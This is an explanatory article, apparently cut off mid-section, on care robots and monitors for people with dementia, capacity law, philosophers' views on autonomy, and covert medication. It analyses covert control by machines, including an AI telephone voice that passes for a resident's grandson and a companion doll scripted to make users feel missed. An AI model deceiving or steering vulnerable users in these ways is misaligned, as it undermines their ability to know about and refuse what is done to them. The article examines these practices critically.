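# Autonomy and covert control in care robots for older adults with cognitive decline

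## What do care robots and monitors do for people with dementia, and when does help become covert control?

Care robots are physical machines that assist, accompany or move a person who needs care, either autonomously or under remote control. Monitoring systems are cameras, radar units, wearables, trackers and home sensors that infer what a person is doing and report it to someone else. People with dementia now live with both, at home and in care homes, and some also talk to conversational AI through a telephone or a doll. These systems remind people about meals, keep them company, watch for falls and occasionally fetch a drink.

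Much of this help is obvious to the person and easy to refuse, but some of it works only because the person doesn't notice it or can't tell what it is. That kind of help was a problem in eldercare long before robots. Carers have hidden pills in jam and told widows that their husbands were still at work.

### Dementia, and why abilities come and go

Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, thinking or judgement severe enough to interfere with everyday life. Several diseases cause it. The most common is Alzheimer's disease, which usually affects memory of recent events first. Vascular dementia follows damage to the brain's blood supply and may worsen in steps. The World Health Organization put the number of people with dementia at 57 million in 2021. In France, about 1.4 million people have Alzheimer's disease, according to a patients' association cited in *En France, l'IA se met au service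 des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026), a news agency report in the Swiss newspaper Blick.

Dementia worsens over years, but a person's abilities can improve or decline within a day or a week. People with Lewy body dementia, in which clumps of protein build up inside nerve cells, may be alert and talkative in the morning and drowsy or hallucinating by mid-afternoon. Doctors count such swings among the main signs of the disease. Delirium is a sudden confusion that an infection, an operation, dehydration or a new medicine can bring on within hours or days. It is more common in people with dementia, and it often clears once a doctor treats the cause. A woman with a urinary infection who can't follow a sentence on Tuesday may, after treatment, be opening her own post two weeks later. Many people with dementia also grow restless or distressed in the late afternoon, which carers call sundowning. Pain,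 noise or a missing hearing aid can make any of these symptoms look worse than they are.

Ability also depends on the task. The law in England and Wales builds on that fact. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 nobody simply "lacks capacity". A person lacks it for a particular matter at a particular time, because of some impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Decision-making capacity consists of four abilities:

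- to understand the information relevant to the decision
- to retain it
- to weigh it
- to communicate a choice, by speech or any other means

Someone who can't do one of these, even with help, can't make that decision. The Act requires a person to retain the information only long enough to decide. American clinicians usually test a similar set of abilities, but with appreciation of one's own situation instead of retention.

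A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease might be asked to choose between soup and an omelette. Both are in front of her, she knows what she likes, and little follows if she regrets her choice. She points at the soup, and she has the capacity to make that decision. An hour later, a nurse offers her a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. She has to understand that the tablet lowers her risk of a stroke she has never had but raises her risk of bleeding. She then has to remember both facts and weigh them against her dislike of tablets. She may forget the first fact while the nurse explains the second, but she might manage on a better morning with a shorter explanation.

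A person with fluctuating capacity can make a given decision at some times but not at others. This raises a hard moral question about which of the person's wishes should count. It also creates a practical problem for designers of these machines, because a diagnosis entered in the settings gives almost no information about whether the person can make a particular decision now.

### What the machines do

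News reports tend to mix products with trials. Among the best-known systems of 2025 and 2026, South Korea's talking dolls and the Navel robots in German care homes are products in daily use. The French AI voice is being tested with a handful of people. The American home robot is on sale, but its caregiving software is still a research prototype.

Care robots are most commonly used for company. Hyodol is a soft, 20-inch doll modelled on a grandchild. The manufacturer counts about 14,500 in use in South Korea, in private homes, on loan from local governments and in nursing homes, according to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026). The doll greets its user, sings, gives reminders about meals and medicine, and plays messages of love. Some of its speech comes from ChatGPT and some from scripts by the company's head, Kim Ji-hee. In one of her earliest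 scripts, the doll greets a user returning home with "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day," then asks her to take it along next time. Kim deliberately made the character dependent because she had met older people who felt empty once nobody needed them.

It is unclear how far the experience with Hyodol carries over to dementia. The two users whom Malay Mail quotes are women in their late seventies who live alone and talk about loneliness. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) followed 12 users for eight months and analysed 13,403 stretches of dialogue. It found that they came to treat the doll as a companion, and the older adults among them treated it as something like family. But the study included only frequent users whom case managers judged able to hold a conversation, and only four of the twelve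 came from the centre for older adults. It therefore can't show what the doll does for people who can no longer follow a conversation.

Staff in some German care homes stay with residents while they use Navel, a 72-centimetre robot with large eyes that chats, tells jokes and runs quizzes. Its Munich maker reports 100 of them in daily use in residential care, according to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*. The fullest account of how staff use it is *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), a case study published by the robot industry's international federation (IFR). It covers two homes in Albershausen and Mannheim run by the Evangelische Heimstiftung, a large non-profit care provider. Staff there started and accompanied the sessions, which lasted 10 to 30 minutes and were held one to one or in groups of up to five. Residents took part voluntarily and could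 leave whenever they liked.

Many residents enjoyed the robot. It saved staff no time, and often took up more, because it couldn't move between rooms by itself and most residents needed help to talk to it. Evangelische Heimstiftung's *Viel Freude bei Bewohnern, hohe Erwartungen bei Mitarbeitenden* (2025) reports that the provider still kept both robots and ordered two more. The provider's own institute ran the study, so the positive findings should be read with some caution. The workload finding needs less, since it went against the provider's hopes.

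The French trials are smaller. At La Septfontoise, a care home in the south-west, seven of the 29 residents with Alzheimer's disease were trying an AI called Livana in September 2026, Blick reported. A care assistant hands a telephone to one of them, Mme R., who is 83, and she hears what sounds like her grandson Bastien. The voice is Livana, which her family and the home's psychologist have set up with happy moments from her life. She tells it that she has paid her taxes, chats for about ten minutes, tires of it and gives the phone back. Livana can calm people during severe agitation without drugs, and it can occupy them while they wait when too few staff are on shift. The home's director insists that it will never replace a professional, but using it to fill in during a staff shortage is at least a small step in that direction.

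At the Broca hospital in Paris, two residents who had volunteered met Miroki, an orange humanoid robot with big ears that leads memory and language exercises. Léa Vecchioni, a psychologist there, said in an interview that some patients are amazed, some are indifferent, and some plainly dislike robots. 游 (2026) relayed the interview for Taiwan's public broadcaster in *法國療養院用AI模擬家人聲音 減緩失智長者焦慮及退化*.

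O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, described for the Associated Press how a robot prompts Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire. Marquis has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and now has dementia. Several times a day, the wheeled robot, which he and his wife call Robbie, rolls into their living room. Its speaker plays a question, such as whether he wants to exercise now, and he answers yes or no. The robot's care protocol, which hangs on the wall, covers exercise, meals, medicine and the evening routine. Prompts to wash come only after Marquis has entered the bathroom. He called the effect freeing, because he had realised that he couldn't remember to wash. His wife can now go out for groceries.

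The laboratory behind Robbie, at the University of New Hampshire, has been running a pilot with five families for about six months each. Sanborn (2025) explained in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* how the robots decide when to act. Sensors around the home track the resident. A protocol starts at a set time, or when the person enters a certain room or does a certain thing. In some cases, the software detects a pattern and offers help unprompted. One participant got a reminder to walk with his wife whenever the temperature passed 65 degrees Fahrenheit. Another had asked for a daily reminder about the right shoes for a walk, then found it intrusive because he already knew which shoes to wear. The university calls the robots fully autonomous. It also says that graduate students maintain them and that they aren't ready for consumers.

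A robot that works autonomously in the home can still depend heavily on relatives. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) left a robot for a week with each of nine people with dementia to lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of mental exercises and conversation. The participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, which the researchers consider better than family-led therapy usually achieves. Family members often had to help start the sessions.

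Watching and reporting is the job that people notice least, and companion devices do it in addition to keeping people company. Users of the Hyodol doll agree in advance that welfare workers may receive certain recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*, written when only about 3,000 dolls were in circulation, adult children and social workers get the day's data and can send messages or learning programmes back through the doll. One New Hampshire household needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night.

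Dedicated fall detectors do little more than detect a fall and alert a carer, who decides what to do. Some use a camera and software that checks the picture for a body on the floor. Others use radar, which sends out radio waves and uses the reflections to work out whether someone is standing or lying down, without producing a picture. The person doesn't have to wear or press anything, which helps people who forget their alarm pendants but also means they may not know the sensor exists.

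Most companion robots only remind users to take their medicines. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* describes how Hyodol, a robot doll, also asks the user to hold its hand once she has taken her dose. Automatic dispensers go further by keeping the tablets in locked compartments, sounding an alarm and releasing only the dose that is due. Many also alert a relative if nobody removes it. Neither holding the doll's hand nor removing the tablet from the dispenser proves that the user swallowed it.

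Staff most want help with lifting, which is also where machines have delivered least. Robbie's model, the Stretch 4, sells for nearly $30,000 and can bring a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw, but it can't lift anyone out of bed. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reported a South Korean survey of 115 nursing home workers, which found that moving and transferring residents was both the heaviest burden and the task with the most demand for robots. In a companion survey of 104 people over 65 living in the community, 31.7 per cent worried about robots touching their bodies. Speakers at the same forum described a feeding robot that had spent a month in a home and humanoids that change a person's posture or help with dressing, all of which are still at the research stage.

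### When help becomes covert control

Covert control means steering what a person does, or what happens to their body, in ways that are hidden from them or that they cannot recognise as steering. To identify it, we can ask whether the person knows that the system is acting on them and whether they could stop it.

| Example | Does the person know? | Could they stop it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
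| A home robot's spoken question about exercise | Yes | Yes, by answering no | Open help |
| A locked dispenser that releases only the tablets now due | Yes | No, the other compartments stay shut | Open control |
| A doll's greeting that makes its owner feel missed when she goes out | She knows the doll is talking, perhaps not that the line can sway her | Yes, she can put the doll away | Borderline |
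| An AI voice on the telephone that passes for a grandson | Probably not | She can end the call | Covert control, though mild |
| A bedroom radar that summons a night aide to lead her back to bed | Perhaps on the day of installation | No | Covert control once she has forgotten it |
| A tablet that a carer has crushed into yoghurt | No | She can refuse the yoghurt, but she can't refuse a medicine she doesn't know is there | Covert control |

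The yoghurt is an example of covert medication, the practice of giving someone medicine in disguised form without their knowledge. It shows why the two questions are linked, since people can only refuse what they know about. The woman who pushes the bowl away is refusing the yoghurt, not the medicine hidden in it. Mme R.'s situation is similar but gentler. She had real power to end the call when she was tired of it, and she did. But if she thought the voice was Bastien's, she had no chance to refuse a conversation with a machine.

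The radar is harder to classify because control starts when someone acts on its alert, not when it records. To the resident, a kind aide just happens to appear whenever her feet touch the floor. Whether this counts as restraint is a legal question with its own tests.

Good dementia carers may change the subject when someone is upset, or leave a coat by the door to suggest a walk, without explaining why. Some of this falls under the definition, but the grid only sorts cases and leaves open which of them are wrong. Law and professional guidance allow even covert medication under strict conditions. A carer's tact also differs from a script because the carer can see how the person reacts and drop the attempt, while a greeting written years ago for thousands of strangers plays the same way even when the person is distressed.

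It is easy to overestimate whether a person with dementia could stop a robot. A spoken "no" works only if the robot's software recognizes what the person says. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) reports a test of an earlier prototype with five people with dementia and three professionals. The people with dementia liked the system, but its speech recognition frequently failed to understand them. Speech is also most likely to be slurred or halting when a person most needs a simple way to stop the robot.

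In the German homes, a staff member sits beside the resident and ends the session when she turns away. In *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in care homes, starting from the premise that such robots couldn't yet provide care without a caregiver's help. They treated this mostly as a burden on staff, which it is, but it has also worked as a safeguard that nobody had to design. Navel's maker wants the robot to move around by itself eventually and, for example, collect residents for lunch. Software would then have to detect when a resident turns away. According to Worldcrunch, Navel already has an algorithm that gauges emotions from facial expressions, but that is much easier than recognising that someone with dementia doesn't want to come.

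The answers can also change while the device and its settings stay the same. At ten in the morning, a woman with Lewy body dementia may know that the voice in the hall comes from the robot her daughter bought. At six in the evening, she may think the same voice is a stranger in the house, and an announced reminder has become something she can neither identify nor switch off. The grid therefore applies to one person, one function and one time of day, and can't classify a product once at the point of sale.

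Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, noted that ethics committees approve projects in this field before they start, but that nobody has studied a project's ethical consequences after it ended. The man in New Hampshire who tired of the shoe reminder could tell researchers what bothered him. Someone with more advanced dementia, using a finished product alone, might stop going for walks instead.

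## Whose wishes count when capacity comes and goes?

Ruth, an invented example, wrote to her daughter soon after her dementia diagnosis, asking her to keep her safe no matter what. Four years later she lives in a care home on a country lane, and at dusk she wants to go for a walk by herself. On some evenings she can explain that there are cars on the lane, that she'll carry a torch and that she'll turn back at the church, but on others she thinks she is going to collect her children from school. Her companion robot can alert the staff or try to talk her out of going.

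Philosophers disagree about whether the letter or the walk should take priority. Under English law, the first question is whether Ruth can make the decision herself, and the answer changes from one evening to the next.

### Dworkin and the authority of the earlier self

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for letting earlier decisions govern. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argued that the reason to respect a choice that is bad for the chooser is that autonomy protects a person's ability to shape a whole life around her own convictions, which he called integrity. He rejected the common explanation that people know their own interests best, because we also let people act against what they take to be their interests. A smoker who wishes she didn't smoke may go on smoking, and a patient may turn down treatment so that somebody else can have it.

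Someone with serious dementia has lost the ability to direct her own life, so on one view her autonomy gives nobody a reason to follow her present choices. Carers still owe her decisions that are good for her, but they remain bound by what she decided before she lost that ability, even if it contradicts what she wants now.

Dworkin tested this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood and then, after an accident, begs for a transfusion. If he begs because he finds that he wants to live, doctors should give him the blood, since he has changed his mind. But if the accident has also deranged him, and he will be appalled by the transfusion when he recovers, Dworkin thought that giving it would violate his autonomy. While deranged, he lacks the capacity to overrule his earlier decision.

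In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin applied the argument to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had signed a refusal of life-saving treatment before she became ill, and he held that her doctors should honour it. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in seeing what one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates critical interests with a sailor's boat, which it makes sense to preserve for his sake even after he dies. In the same way, Margo still has an interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading, even after she has forgotten that interest.

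Dworkin's argument depends on Margo still being the person who signed, and he admitted that many of his conclusions would fail if she weren't. He also admitted that they were austere. Many people would be outraged if doctors used a form signed years earlier to deny care to a patient pleading for her life. He replied that there may be humane reasons to treat her, but that doing so would violate her autonomy.

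Ruth's letter supports putting safety first less strongly than it seems to. Dworkin required an actual past decision that considered the person's present circumstances, and he wouldn't let others infer one from her habits. Ruth may have been thinking of gas taps and strangers at the door. Unless she had also considered being kept indoors in the evenings against her will, the letter is only evidence of what would be good for her.

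Ruth's good evenings are harder for Dworkin to deal with. In a note, he considered a patient who takes command of her life now and then but wants something different each time. He denied that such a patient has autonomy "periodically", because the capacity he had in mind was to give structure to a continuing life. That is consistent, but it could mean that Ruth's clear account of the lane, the torch and the church carries no authority even while she is giving it. However, Dworkin accepted that mildly demented people keep their right to autonomy if their choices are reasonably stable and in character. Ruth may qualify if she has always walked in the evenings and makes the same plan every time she is lucid.

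### Dresser and the person who is here now

Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, thought that this gave past wishes too much weight. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argued that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, she had already argued in 1986 that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that a patient's old interests went unfulfilled, but serving them now cannot change that. Dresser also drew on the theory that memory and character make someone the same person over time. If that is true, severe dementia may leave a new individual whom the old one has no right to govern.

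Dworkin uses the sailor's boat to answer the first argument: an interest in how things turn out can continue after the person stops thinking about it. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that a period of dementia does limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, and that staying alive matters more and matters to the patient now. That seems right for Margo. The claim about identity is weaker, and Dresser's position doesn't need it. It also fits Ruth badly, because a person doesn't become someone else in the evening and change back by morning.

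If her present experience decides the matter, the letter counts for much less than what the walks are like for her and what they could lead to. Staff have to find out whether she comes back hungry and cheerful or ends up crying at the bus stop. They also have to think beyond tonight, because a broken hip would affect how she feels for months.

### Jaworska and what a person still values

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska disputed Dworkin's premises that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She thought he had confused the ability to hold convictions with the ability to work out how to act on them. Alzheimer's disease can damage a woman's short-term memory so badly that she can't plan an afternoon, yet she may still care about her family and believe in helping others. Jaworska held that such a woman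 keeps her authority as long as she can value things, even if she has no view of her life as a whole, and that carers can do the planning for her.

A person in cognitive decline may keep some values but lose others that once balanced them. Ruth may still prize her independence but have forgotten how much she feared dying in a ditch. If carers act on the values she has left, they may respect only part of what she cared about. Jaworska accepts that the surviving values are usually a reduced version of the original set, but she thinks they are the ones that count because the person still holds them.

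Other critics of Dworkin require even less of a person for their present choices to count. Seana Shiffrin argued that controlling one's experience through choice deserves protection, even when the choice expresses a mere preference. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly defends some right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it gives. Dworkin's defenders can agree that this liberty matters and still deny that it outranks a considered conviction.

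On Jaworska's account, somebody has to ask Ruth why she wants to walk. If she answers that she has always walked alone and won't be led about like a child, she is stating a value, and staff should look for a way to make the walk possible. She may be able to say this even on an evening when she couldn't find the church. When she sets off to fetch her children, she is also acting on a value, her concern for them, but the walk can't serve it. A phone call to her daughter might. A robot that only tells her it's getting dark addresses neither value.

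### Relational autonomy and the right to support

Ruth would need help to act on any of this, but some philosophers don't regard autonomy that depends on help as inferior. According to theories of relational autonomy, people make and carry out choices with others' help throughout their lives. *Rethinking autonomy in Alzheimer's disease*, on The Brains Blog, applies this idea to dementia. It argues that people with Alzheimer's disease still value things and depend on others as everybody does, and it calls for institutions to involve them in decisions. On this view, a daughter who remembers the route and a carer who finds the torch would be part of how Ruth decides.

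People who help someone sustain a choice can also steer her away from it. A daughter who dislikes her mother's walks can mention the cold every time her mother reaches for her coat. Relational theorists can answer this concern by judging relationships on whether they expand what a person can do or train her to comply. That test is sensible, but an outsider may find it hard to apply because a compliant resident and a contented one can look much the same.

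Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to provide the support they need to exercise it. In its General Comment No. 1 of 2014, the committee that monitors the convention went further and called on states to replace substitute decision-making, in which one person decides for another, with supported decision-making. Under the committee's interpretation, people must keep their legal right to decide even when they are found to lack mental capacity. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, but English courts still apply the capacity test and the best interests standard.

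Pope (2023) points out in *Advance Directives*, a teaching handout, that support and substitution differ in who stays in charge. The handout advises restoring a patient's capacity where possible so that she can speak for herself. At eleven in the morning, staff could talk to Ruth about her walks, with her hearing aids in and photographs of the lane on the table. The Mental Capacity Act likewise forbids treating a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed.

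Support sometimes fails. It can't help an unconscious patient reach a decision, and on a bad evening Ruth may sincerely believe that her children are seven and nine. When real efforts can't establish what someone wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. Critics object that this is still deciding for her under another name, and in the hardest cases that objection is fair. But the instruction does change the decider's question from whether the walk is good for Ruth to whether she would choose it. Even then, the letter and the coat by the door both express her will, and the committee's formula doesn't rank them.

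### How English judges handle fluctuation

The code of practice to the Mental Capacity Act ties an assessment of capacity to the time when the decision has to be made. This works well for signing a will but less well for decisions that recur all day, and in three cases judges have considered a longer period instead. None of those cases involved dementia, so how far the rulings apply to people who have it is partly a matter of inference.

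*Fluctuating capacity*, a post on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes the case of CDM, a 64-year-old woman with a personality disorder and unstable diabetes who wanted to leave her care home and return to her own home. In 2018 a judge ruled that she had capacity when she made appropriate decisions about her diabetes and lacked it when she made manifestly inappropriate ones. This is hard to reconcile with the Mental Capacity Act, under which an unwise decision isn't enough to show incapacity. The ruling is also circular, because CDM could keep the right to decide only by agreeing with her doctors.

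When *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* returned to court in February 2019, Mr Justice Newton (2019) took a different approach. He treated managing diabetes as one "macro-decision", because diet, blood tests, insulin and hospital admission depend on one another. A psychologist had told him that even eating a carrot has to be judged against what the patient ate before and will eat later. CDM might sometimes have the capacity for a small decision, but she lacked the capacity to manage her diabetes as a whole, so Newton held that the question of fluctuating capacity didn't arise.

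CDM's side had argued that this would take away decisions she could make, and proposed separate groups for diet, blood tests, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment. Newton saw the logical appeal of this but thought the evidence about CDM weighed against it. He also stressed that the answer depends on the individual, which makes the ruling a poor basis for a general rule about diabetes, let alone about walks.

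In July 2019 Sir Mark Hedley decided the case of PWK, a young man who could seem capable when relaxed but was sometimes overwhelmed by anxiety. Hedley distinguished isolated decisions, such as making a will, from decisions that must be made repeatedly and perhaps at short notice. For repeated decisions he took a longitudinal view, which starts from the position that the person lacks capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy quotes his qualification that the closer the person is to capacity when the decision is made, the more weight his views must carry, and that any decision must remain open to change.

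The third case concerned PG, a 34-year-old woman with an intellectual disability, autism and traits of a personality disorder. She could weigh up risks when calm but often couldn't when frightened, perhaps by a siren, and she had run into the road and got into a stranger's car. An assessor would probably see her when she was calm, but her carers had to deal with her at the roadside. Her lawyers asked for an anticipatory declaration, an order that states in advance when someone will lack capacity. Another judge had made one in 2019 for DN, an autistic man who generally had capacity but lost it during "meltdowns". His care plan described what triggered them.

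In *A Local Authority v PG & Ors* (2023), Mrs Justice Lieven declined to take an approach that would have required care workers to judge PG's capacity from moment to moment. Their answers might have varied with how much of an episode each had seen. She instead declared that PG lacked capacity to make decisions about her care and about contact with others, but made clear that carers should protect PG's autonomy as far as possible and interfere only as much as her safety required. She didn't think either approach was better in general, because the choice depends on how a particular person loses capacity.

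Later cases confirm that courts don't automatically take the longitudinal view. *Anticipatory declarations, reliance on sections 5 & 6 of the Mental Capacity Act*, a note by the law firm Blake Morgan, reports a ruling about a woman who sometimes dissociated. The judge declined to take the longitudinal view because her lapses in capacity affected relatively infrequent, isolated decisions. In *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors*, a psychiatrist told Ms Justice Henke (2025) that an 18-year-old woman's lapses were "contextually predictable". The psychiatrist thought carers could work with anticipatory declarations if the criteria were clear and objective. Henke dismissed the council's application because the evidence showed that the young woman had capacity.

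The question of Ruth's walk comes up every evening, so a court might take the longitudinal view and start by presuming that she lacks capacity. That would give staff a clear rule, but it would also take the decision from her on evenings when she could have made it herself. If talk of fetching the children is a reliable sign of her bad evenings, DN's case looks like the better model.

Most such decisions never reach a judge. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's comment on PG explains that, outside court, carers must reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity at the time they need her consent. Someone therefore has to talk to Ruth tonight, unless software can judge her capacity, which is a separate question. If she can't decide, the decision must be made in her best interests, and the decision-maker must consider both her present wishes and any relevant statement she wrote while she had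 capacity. The Act gives neither priority, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser.

### Can Ruth bind herself in advance?

An advance directive is an instruction about care for a time when its author can't decide. In England and Wales, an adult can legally bind others to her refusal of a future treatment, but she can't require anyone to provide one. Ruth's letter refuses nothing, so it counts only as evidence of her wishes. Every kind of directive is also limited by its author's inexperience. Dworkin himself noted that people aren't the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never experienced. Someone who later finds that life with dementia suits her may no longer be able to revise her directive.

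In a self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast, a person asks others to overrule her own later objections. The usual example is someone with bipolar disorder who, while well, asks doctors to treat her during her next episode even if she resists. She can say whether they did right once she recovers, but a person with advanced dementia may never be able to.

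*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that autonomy requires us to honour only the desires we can still attribute to the person. A sleeping patient still has her desires, but it's much less clear that Ruth still has a desire for safety while she is pulling at the door.

Ruth's lucid mornings help because she can reread the letter then and confirm it or tear it up. The comment on PG similarly recommends working with the person to set out what she would like to happen when she may lack capacity. Ruth might write, "If I talk about fetching the children, come with me. Otherwise let me go." That instruction is recent and specific, and she can change it next week. Someone still has to judge which kind of evening it is. If staff treat her objection as proof that she has lost capacity, no objection can succeed, and they have repeated the mistake of the 2018 ruling on CDM.

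### What should the robot do?

The fullest ethical framework for a home companion comes from a European project called ACCOMPANY, which adapted a mobile robot, the Care-O-bot, for older people living alone. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, set out six values that its design should promote:

- autonomy: setting one's own goals and choosing the means
- independence: carrying out those goals without needing other people's permission, help or resources
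- enablement: having the means to realise one's goals and choices
- safety: being able to avoid pain and harm readily
- privacy: pursuing one's goals unobserved
- social connectedness: regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet

Autonomy normally comes first when autonomy and safety conflict. An older woman who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame may make that choice, and she should be able to switch off the robot's prompts about the frame. Safety takes priority only when the threatened harm is major. Sorell and Draper accept that a fall may be minor at 45 and serious at 90, but they want a high threshold so that caution doesn't override autonomy altogether. The robot also shouldn't normally report on its user without her permission, although it may sometimes have to report a fall against her wishes.

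They wrote for people with "near complete cognitive functioning", which Ruth has only on some evenings. One of their examples shows where the framework begins to fail. They would have a robot refuse to drop its user off a balcony even if she had made a competent decision to die, because the robot normally couldn't tell that the decision was competent. A robot at Ruth's door is in much the same position every evening. If that uncertainty always justifies overriding her, the framework puts autonomy first in name only, but if the uncertainty never does, the robot will let her leave to collect children who are now in their fifties.

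Dignity is a rival standard for judging care robots. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, focused on social dignity, which rises and falls with how other people treat us, rather than the inviolable dignity that every human being has. They argued that a robot may protect social dignity better than a human carer can in tasks that people prefer to do alone, such as using the toilet, but that help with meals should mostly come from humans. They also discussed an earlier paper in which Sharkey and Sharkey found dignity unsuitable for this purpose because nobody could say how robots would affect it. In Ruth's case, dignity is most useful for deciding how to treat her. Marching her back across the car park in front of visitors would violate her dignity, but the concept gives little help in deciding whether to stop her.

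The capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum asks what a person is able to do and be. Nussbaum's list includes both bodily health and free movement, and she resists trading one for the other. A home therefore fails Ruth if it keeps her safe by ending her walks, and also if it lets her wander into traffic. The approach gives the manager a reason to find out what a lit path around the garden would cost. Sorell and Draper object that a single standard of human flourishing favours some stages of life over others and suits old age badly. The objection has some force against a fixed list, but much less against asking what would make a walk possible for an 81-year-old.

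An alert takes away some of Ruth's privacy, but it brings someone who can ask where she is going and offer to come along. Talking her out of going avoids that visit but can easily become covert control. If the robot keeps changing the subject until the light has gone, she may spend the evening indoors without knowing that it was trying to keep her there. One plain reminder that it's dark, which she can ignore, is hard to object to on any of these views.

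After that, the robot should probably call someone if she talks about the school run. If she gives her usual account of the torch and the church, it should let her go, and alert staff only if she isn't back by a time she agreed to that morning.

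## When may medicine be given in secret, and what follows for machines?

If Ruth insists on her walk, staff have to argue with her, go with her or stand in her way. But if she refuses a tablet, they can crush it into her porridge, and she may never learn that anyone overruled her. English law allows covert medication for some people who lack capacity, but carers must first follow a procedure involving a prescriber, a pharmacist and someone who can speak for the patient. A machine that hands out pills or serves food should meet at least the same standard.

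### How common it is

Treloar and colleagues surveyed 34 residential, nursing and inpatient units in south-east England and reported in 2000 that 71 per cent of them hid medicine in food or drink at least sometimes. According to *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, these units cared for patients with dementia. A doctor had taken part in the decision in only 10 of them, and only 11 had documented the practice. The survey couldn't show how many residents swallowed hidden medicine because it counted units rather than residents.

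Kirkevold and Engedal (2004), in *Concealment of drugs in food and beverages in nursing homes*, reported that figure for Norway. Their interviewers questioned the carers who best knew each of 1,926 nursing home residents. In the previous seven days, carers had hidden medicine at least once from 11 per cent of residents in ordinary units and 17 per cent in special dementia units. In 95 per cent of these cases they did it routinely. The residents' records mentioned it in only 96 of 241 cases, or 40 per cent. That share was 57 per cent when a doctor had made the decision and 23 per cent when the decision-maker was unknown.

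The most common reason, in 54 per cent of cases, was that the resident refused the medicine or spat it out. Another 28 per cent had trouble swallowing. Trouble swallowing explains why a carer would mix a tablet into food, but not why she would do so without telling the resident.

Residents who got medicine covertly were more likely than others to be on antipsychotics, anti-anxiety drugs and epilepsy drugs, all of which can sedate, and less likely to be on heart drugs. Kirkevold and Engedal suspected that staff were using the sedating drugs to control disturbed behaviour, which raises the separate question of restraint. One week of data can't prove this, since residents with severe dementia might have received more of these drugs anyway, but it does suggest that only part of covert medication is life-saving treatment. Covert medication was less common on wards with more staff.

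Other studies measure different things. *Medication administration in nursing homes* reports that 305 of 540 nurses said they hid medicine in food, but its questionnaire was mainly about swallowing difficulties. Solberg (2021) found that nurses in Norwegian nursing homes altered pills, for instance by crushing them, in 20.5 per cent of 273 observed dispensing episodes. Nurses may crush a pill at the resident's request, so that figure doesn't show how often medicine was given covertly.

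A recent London audit looks more reassuring. For *Natural language processing application to identify covert administration of medicines*, Majkic, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) wrote software to search a large mental health trust's electronic notes for "covert" within a few words of "medication" and of terms such as "given" or "took". They checked a sample of the results by hand and confirmed that 43 patients had received covert medicine. Staff had documented a capacity assessment and a best interests meeting for 41 of them, and had asked the pharmacy for advice about 33.

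However, the software can find only what somebody wrote down. The Norwegian interviewers asked carers directly, and most of the cases they heard about were not in the records. The London notes did include one family who were hiding medicine without any professional's approval.

Practice is also uneven. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), rated the nursing home Hilltop Hall inadequate. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, inspectors there couldn't always find the capacity and best interests decisions that should have been in the files of residents given medicine covertly.

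### The case for hiding medicine, and the case against

Refusing medicine can be dangerous. In the Court of Protection's *An NHS Trust v XB & Ors* (2020), the judge declared it lawful to hide blood pressure medicine from a patient with paranoid schizophrenia who lacked the capacity to consent to it. If carers don't hide medicine that a patient badly needs, they may have to give it by force. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* reports that supporters of covert medication consider it far less intrusive than holding someone down for an injection. A systematic review, *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, found a similar defence in care homes, where hiding medicine also takes less time than coaxing or coercing people.

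That comparison is fair only if force is the real alternative. Nobody is likely to hold an old woman down to give her a laxative. If she refuses it, the realistic alternatives are to skip it or try something else, and a secret dose is much harder to defend when compared with those.

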